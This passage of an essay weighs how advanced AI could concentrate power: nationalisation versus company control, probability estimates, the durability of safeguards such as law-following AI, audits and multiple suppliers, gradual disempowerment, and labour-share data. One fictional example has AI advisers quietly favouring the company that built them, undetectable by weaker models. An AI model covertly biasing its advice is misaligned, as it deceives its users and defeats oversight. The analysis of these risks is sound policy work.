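Linch, a reader who commented on the essay, thought it much more likely that the government would take control first, by partly or fully nationalising AI companies. In Linch's view, the executive branch would then control which models the companies released and what goals they trained into them. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's export order had led Anthropic to switch off its two best models.

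The order is good evidence that a government can stop a company when it knows what the company has and doesn't yet depend on it. Stopping the company would be harder in Cotra's scenario, because it might have hidden its newest model or might already supply the AI that runs the army's networks. But the company would have to keep its progress secret from officials for months, and its staff, investors and cloud suppliers could each reveal it. The government could also cut off its electricity. Linch therefore seems right that the government would probably act first. This isn't very reassuring, as Linch also recognised, because nationalisation would give the same AI to people who already command an army.

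### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus, tries to estimate how likely the different routes are. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that somebody has solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people who control it intend.

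Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders, presumably without such an ally, add up to only about 8%. The main reason, which also underlies Linch's reply, is that a government would probably notice a company on its territory growing dangerously strong and could step in.

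These figures are one person's judgements, combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. Models that multiply such guesses can be very sensitive to changes in them. If a hypothetical route had five necessary steps, each with a 74% chance, the whole route would have a chance of about 22%. At 64% a step, that would be 11%, and at 84%, 42%. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a step such as a legislature reacting too late is 64% or 84% likely.

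Other people's guesses are very different. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy at more than 50%, though this isn't quite the same as rule by fewer than 25 people.

The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is then solved. Someone who gave the first a 70% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happened, would put the overall chance at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 8%. The lower figure doesn't mean the future is safer, because it leaves out the risk of AI that nobody controls taking power from everyone.

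These figures imply about a 77% chance that a tiny group would fail to take control even with very capable and obedient AI. If such AI were enough to put the group in charge, that chance should be close to zero. The 77% alone doesn't show that the outcome is contingent, because people can be uncertain about something already settled, such as how a coin landed before they look at it. The reasoning behind the 8% is more informative, because it implies that the same AI would give a company leader more or less power depending on whether a government was watching and willing to act.

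### Would the safeguards last?

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power. They still expect safeguards to help, partly because leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. A safeguard is more likely to last if no single person can remove it, and if keeping it doesn't make a company or country fall behind rivals that drop it.

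AI that obeys the law should refuse to help with an openly illegal coup. A developer could remove this safeguard by retraining the model, and so could a head of government who controlled the developer or the army's own copy of the model. Rivals would gain little from removing it, because most customers want legal work and a robot that won't fire on its own parliament can fight abroad as well as any other. A company that kept the safeguard might still lose some government contracts, as Anthropic did when it refused uses that the Pentagon considered lawful.

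An executive coup can be legal at nearly every stage. A president who fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists can change the law, and an AI that obeys the law will then obey the president. Its designers could train it to defend a few things, such as regular elections, even if the law changed, but then a handful of engineers would be deciding which laws mattered most. There may also be no time to ask a judge. The courts took months over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, whereas a robot outside parliament might have a few minutes to decide whether an order is legal.

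Sharing access to the best AI models would stop plotters from having AI that nobody else had. A company that sold its best research model while its rivals kept theirs private would help those rivals catch up, so Cotra's version of this safeguard needs a law. If the law covered every American company, none would lose out to another, but they might all lose some of their lead over Chinese companies that learned from the models. Congress could repeal the law, and a president could weaken it by not enforcing it.

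80,000 Hours suggests a narrower version, in which developers share capabilities too dangerous for general release only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. This should burden developers much less. But company executives could end a voluntary arrangement, and a president might be able to restrict it by classifying the model. Congress would also need its own computers and experts, because a committee that can ask a model only a few hundred questions can't match a ministry that runs a million copies of it.

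Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one company controls all of it. The head of government or the defence ministry could drop this rule. Using several suppliers costs more and makes systems harder to connect, but it also protects an army against a fault or hack that would disable all its machines at once. A state competing with rivals might therefore benefit from the rule, or at least lose little by keeping it.

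*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) explains that the number of suppliers can be misleading, because dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering it. Suppose a government has three backup systems for regaining control of its army's networks, two in company A's data centres and one in company B's. A plotter who controls only company A can't stop the backup at company B. If the government moves that backup to company A to save money, the plotter can block all three, even if three different developers supplied the models.

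Having several suppliers can also make it easier for a government to get its way, as when the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. A sole supplier could have insisted on its limits on how its AI was used, but it would also have had more power over the Pentagon. Using several suppliers therefore does more to keep companies from controlling the state than to protect citizens from abuse by the state.

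Outside auditors could check whose interests a model serves and whether executives have bypassed their company's rules. Companies can withdraw from voluntary audits or limit what the auditors see, and under the September 2026 commitments the auditors report to a committee of the company's own directors. A law could make audits compulsory and send the results to a public body. Audits are cheap compared with chips, but in a very close race a delay of a few weeks could be a serious disadvantage. Davidson and colleagues also warn that auditors may miss things if a developer's AI is far ahead of their own.

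Auditing a government is even harder. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that companies can't easily police how governments use their models, because contracts often forbid them from keeping any data. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to monitor this use themselves. Government officials have been able to refuse an illegal order, delay it or tell a journalist about it, but AI may replace them too.

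Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. If that means 2,000 soldiers in an army of 400,000, the limit would be 0.5% of the army, far less than many generals command. A workable rule would probably have to restrict what one person can order inside the country, for example by requiring a second approval, rather than how many machines that person commands. This restriction would give a foreign enemy little advantage, but a head of government who controlled both approvals could get around it.

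### Could safeguards concentrate power themselves?

A government would usually have to enforce these safeguards. 80,000 Hours concedes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. One comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong summary of the report, describes a cynical scenario in which leaders respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. 80,000 Hours also worries that people who expect someone else to seize power may try to do so first.

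A safeguard that moves power from companies to a government could increase the total risk. *Paths to extreme power concentration* attributes about 8 of its estimated 23 percentage points of risk to company leaders. Suppose, for simplicity, that heads of government account for the other 15. If nationalisation halved the risk from companies to 4 points but raised the risk from governments by a third, to 20, the total would rise from 23 to 24. The effect on governments is invented, but a rise of only 4 points would cancel the benefit.

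80,000 Hours gives a fictional example of how this might happen. A government that fears China puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. One company supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour that company. Outsiders have only weaker models that can't detect the bias. By the end, the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

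Davidson and colleagues would try to avoid this by dividing the oversight, with technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive. They also argue that neither a government nor a company can remove every safeguard alone. For example, a president can't simply switch off restrictions that a company has built into its service, and a company can't abolish government oversight.

This arrangement is sensible as long as the two sides stay independent. It fails if a president and a chief executive work together, which is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate. Only people whom neither of them controlled, such as judges, legislators with their own experts or the staff of a rival company, could then obstruct them.

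These safeguards would be even less effective against an autocracy that overtook the democracies in AI. Its ruler could ignore them at home, and a democratic leader who wanted to remove the safeguards could point to that ruler as the reason.

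## Could people lose power through competition, without anyone seizing it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if nobody planned it, nobody broke a law and every AI model did what its owner asked. Companies, officials and consumers would each hand a little more work to AI because it was cheaper or better. Safeguards against coups make it harder for somebody to carry out a plan, so they would not prevent this. For example, a robot that refuses illegal orders would offer no protection because nobody would need to give it one.

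### How it could happen without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems has ever been able to run without human work. For example, cafés cater to people's tastes because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their labour. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

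Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left others to people. If AI could do nearly all mental work, displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move to, and a firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for workers, but not for software. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, so people might become uncompetitive sooner.

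Governments would face similar pressure. Besides replacing soldiers and taxpayers, AI might draft and interpret so much of the law that neither citizens nor politicians could follow it without help. Elections could continue, but the winners would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their believers tended to disappear too. If AI wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea might spread without many human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists wrote about Sydney, developers trained later models on text that included those stories, and some unrelated models will now imitate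 it after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without people.

Each of these changes could speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to get laws and attitudes that favour more automation. If a government responded to automation by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would have enough to live on, but they would depend on the government's payments while it no longer needed their taxes. This is probably the best argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it explains why solving the economic problem might make the political one worse.

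Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, people can't afford necessities because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first need not lead to the second, since people with a small but secure share of a very rich economy could live well for a long time. Neither outcome requires a human ruling class. A few owners might end up in charge, or AI systems might make most decisions with nobody in charge.

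### Governments that live on AI revenue

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on the people and organisations that would stay powerful. They extend the resource curse to AI, which, like oil, takes a lot of capital to exploit and tends to have few owners. In their view, powerful organisations care about ordinary people either because those people make them money or because they can threaten their power. A government that taxes engineers has a reason to pay for schools. They argue that a government living on AI revenue would have no financial reason to employ human teachers, even if parents always preferred them.

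Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other countries' figures look more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is a democracy despite its oil revenue, so this measure can't show whether citizens have lost power. At most, it identifies governments that could ignore their citizens and still fund themselves.

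The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion.

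Resource revenue didn't determine how these two rulers treated people, but neither population gained much say in government. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat of revolt. They add that a ruler who had bought off his people could always go back to repressing them. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because it won't run out, so rulers would have no reason to prepare for a time when they needed workers again.

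### What both arguments assume

Drago and Laine explicitly reject the view that the outcome is inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. But both works rely on a determinist step, in which organisations that keep people involved eventually lose to those that don't, whatever anyone prefers. That step holds only if rivalry is strong, AI replaces nearly all human work, and governments neither agree on limits nor share out the proceeds effectively.

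Competition between firms could easily be strong enough to make them replace workers with AI. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. If a firm spends $10 million a year, half of it on junior staff, a rival that replaced those staff with AI could do the same work for $6 million. The first firm would then have to do the same or close.

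Rivalry between states is different, because a country can replace all its clerks with AI and still let them vote. As in the selection calculation, the advantage of using AI is separate from the advantage of letting only a few people rule. Elections cost very little, but supporting millions of people without jobs would cost a lot, and a government can't also spend that money on chips or weapons. Competition would therefore put more pressure on the financial support people receive than on their right to vote.

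For people to lose power through competition, AI would have to replace nearly all labour, because workers' bargaining power depends on whether others can do without them as well as on how much they earn. Suppose AI performs 99 of the 100 steps in running a port, and a few people perform the last one. They might receive only 2% of the port's income, but they could still stop every ship by striking, until AI can do the last step too. Workers could therefore keep much of their power until quite late and then lose it quickly.

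Wages might not give much warning either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, which Drago and Laine mention, AI stops taking over new tasks and wages eventually recover. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether some valuable work remains that AI can't do or that the law reserves for people.

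### Would people put up with it?

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the process but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs, or expect to, can organise. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Displaced professionals may be better at organising than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. People whose jobs depend on AI might organise to defend it. Countries would also respond differently, and the European Union's social protections might absorb job losses that caused serious unrest elsewhere. A prediction of disempowerment could even frighten people into preventing it.

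This is a good objection to the idea that people would lose power smoothly and worldwide, but a weaker one to the idea that they would eventually lose it. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers, and mechanised mills spread despite their resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before people revolted, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in charge. It doesn't specify when resistance would succeed. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, which suggests that resistance works best before people become dispensable.

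Voters might not need that kind of leverage, because they would still have legal control over taxes and property. Most 80-year-olds do no paid work and receive more from the government than they pay in tax, yet political parties compete hard for their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and governments still need those workers. No democracy has had an electorate in which almost everyone was effectively retired.

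AI could also help voters keep track of what officials do. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used ordinary internet searches, so AI's main advantage may be that it takes less effort. In Brazil, activists started a project in 2016 whose software, Rosie, finds and publishes suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

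Page thinks this would work only if the agents served their users and no AI company had much influence over what the agents said. He also describes the opposite possibility. In its last years, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch roughly 16 million people. At the same ratio, watching everyone in the United States would take about 6 million people, any of whom might talk. AI could do most of that work without them.

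Better information about officials helps most when someone can remove those officials from office. Rosie can find a false restaurant bill, but a court, a parliament or voters have to act on it. Page's hopeful scenario therefore still needs elections and courts, though it could make both work better while they last.

### How soon could AI replace most workers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, because developers have to turn new methods into reliable products, and organisations then have to change how they work, which takes especially long where mistakes are dangerous. They compared this with factories' slow conversion to electric motors. They also expected more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

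AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then, so anyone who expected technical limits to protect most office jobs for decades should be less confident now. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was mainly about organisations, so better models alone don't refute it.

The evidence about organisations is less clear. S&P Global (2026) quotes an economist at the bank ING who says AI has raised productivity and let many firms delay or reduce hiring. Drago and Laine expected automation to begin this way, with fewer jobs for new graduates before any large layoffs. But firms may also be hiring less because they took on too many people after the pandemic.

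Offices may change faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. To use electricity, a factory owner had to move machines and sometimes put up a new building, whereas a manager may only have to give an AI agent access to software the company already uses. Hospitals, building sites and courts will probably take longer, because much of their work is physical or the law requires a person to take responsibility.

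Slower adoption would give voters more time but might not change the outcome. If AI took over 3% of the remaining paid work each year, and no new work replaced it, half would be left after about 23 years. At 15% a year, the same decline would take just over four years. Americans could hold five or six presidential elections in the first case but perhaps only one in the second.

### Workers' share of American income

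Workers' share of national income is the obvious figure to watch, and it is already at a record low in the United States. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on track to make up less than half of gross domestic income for a full year, for the first time since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts workers' share of output at 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a three-point fall in one quarter.

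We would expect these records if AI were starting to replace workers, but most of the decline in the labor share happened earlier. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, reports that the share stayed around 63% until the end of the twentieth century and has been falling since the early 2000s. After the pandemic it fell to 1.6 points below its earlier level, in a pattern much like previous recoveries. The fall came from changes within industries, not from growth in industries that employ fewer people. AI could cause such changes, but so could many other things, and the New York Fed did not test for AI separately.

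On the Bureau's measure, the American labour share has fallen by about ten points, which also complicates Kulveit and colleagues' account, which treats it as stable at around 60% for over a century. Americans have kept the vote, so a moderate fall in workers' share evidently doesn't take away their political rights, though it may weaken their position in other ways. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) says workers' bargaining position has been much weaker since the labour shortages of the pandemic.

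Inflation can lower the share without any new technology. The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple formula:

change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

Suppose pay rises by 4%, prices by 3% and output per hour by 2%. The labour share then falls by about 1%, from 53% of income to 52.5%. If an oil shock pushes inflation up to 4%, the share falls to about 51.9%, even without any new software. The United States had an oil shock of this kind in 2026.

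Tax rules also affect the measured labour share. Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share since 2000 reflects business owners who changed their companies' legal form and now report some of their pay as profit. If a dentist did this, some of their income would be counted as capital income instead of labour income, even though their work hadn't changed.

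Economists disagree about how much of the rest of the fall in labour's share to blame on AI. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall mostly came before the AI boom. S&P Global calls technological change, particularly AI, a leading contributor since the pandemic. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) goes further and treats a falling labour share as the "surefire marker" of AI agent adoption.

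The reasoning behind that claim is partly right. In a standard economic model, if machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using 10% more machinery per worker, workers' share of income stays the same. If AI makes it easier to replace workers with machines, firms will use much more machinery and workers' share will fall. But inflation, taxes or companies' greater power to raise prices can also reduce that share, so a fall alone doesn't show that AI agents are the cause.

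A better test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, as economists compared industries with different exposure to computerised machine tools. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and other capital, and counting the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. That count would be hard to collect, but it would be better evidence of who is in control than wage statistics.

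### Sharing the income from AI

Governments could make up for lost wages by owning part of the AI economy or by taxing it. The table shows how large a public stake would have to be, in round numbers. It assumes that total income starts at 100, split equally between workers and owners, and that the public receives its full share of the owners' income.

| Workers' share falls to | Stake needed to keep the public's share of income at 50% | Stake needed to keep the public's income at 50 if total income doubles |
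|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | None |
| 25% | 33% | None |
| 10% | 44% | 17% |
| 0% | 50% | 25% |

If the public started with half of all income, and total income then grew tenfold while workers earned nothing, a 5% share would keep the public's income unchanged. Countries could therefore afford to keep everyone comfortable in a fast-growing AI economy, even while competing with less generous rivals. But the public's share would have fallen from half to 5%, and the owners of the rest could easily outspend everyone else on politics. This is the milder kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

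A government would be better off acquiring its stake early. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion costs $100 billion, but if the company grows to $20 trillion, the same stake costs $2 trillion. By then the company's owners might also be powerful enough to refuse to sell.

Early ownership isn't enough if people can't hold on to it. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled several of the most valuable firms. A fund that nobody can sell avoids that problem, but politicians can still cut its payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least respond by voting, and in 2018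 they elected a governor who had promised larger payments.

Public ownership may also create a new danger. If the fund's managers can vote its shares, whoever appoints them gains influence over the AI companies. A fund without voting rights avoids this, but the public then receives money without any control over the companies.

In principle, a tax could raise as much as a stake, and a legislature could wait to introduce it until wages began to fall. But the legislature would have to act while it could still make the companies pay. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind those that didn't. Companies can move profits abroad fairly easily, but they can't easily move a data centre that took years to build, so taxes on the use of computing power might be harder to escape. Countries can also agree not to undercut one another. More than 130 countries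 backed a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021, although the United States later secured an exemption from the main rules for American multinationals.

International limits on what AI may do would probably have to come earlier than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if only some countries required that humans make important decisions, the richest economies might be those whose people had the least control. If every major country required judges or police commanders to be human, for example, none would lose ground to the others. But governments would have to write the rule and find a way to check compliance while their leaders still had reason to care what citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because countries would be more tempted to cheat as they gave up more value by complying.

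Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically useful, first with AI that assists workers and later with AI that serves individual users. Developers would have to build the assistants while workers still had wages. But Drago and Laine also predict that people will eventually slow AI down and make its results worse. If so, even an excellent assistant would protect a worker's job only for a while, and firms would then employ people only if a law or a subsidy gave them a reason to. Workers would need enough political power to get such a law passed, and to keep it once employers began asking for exemptions.
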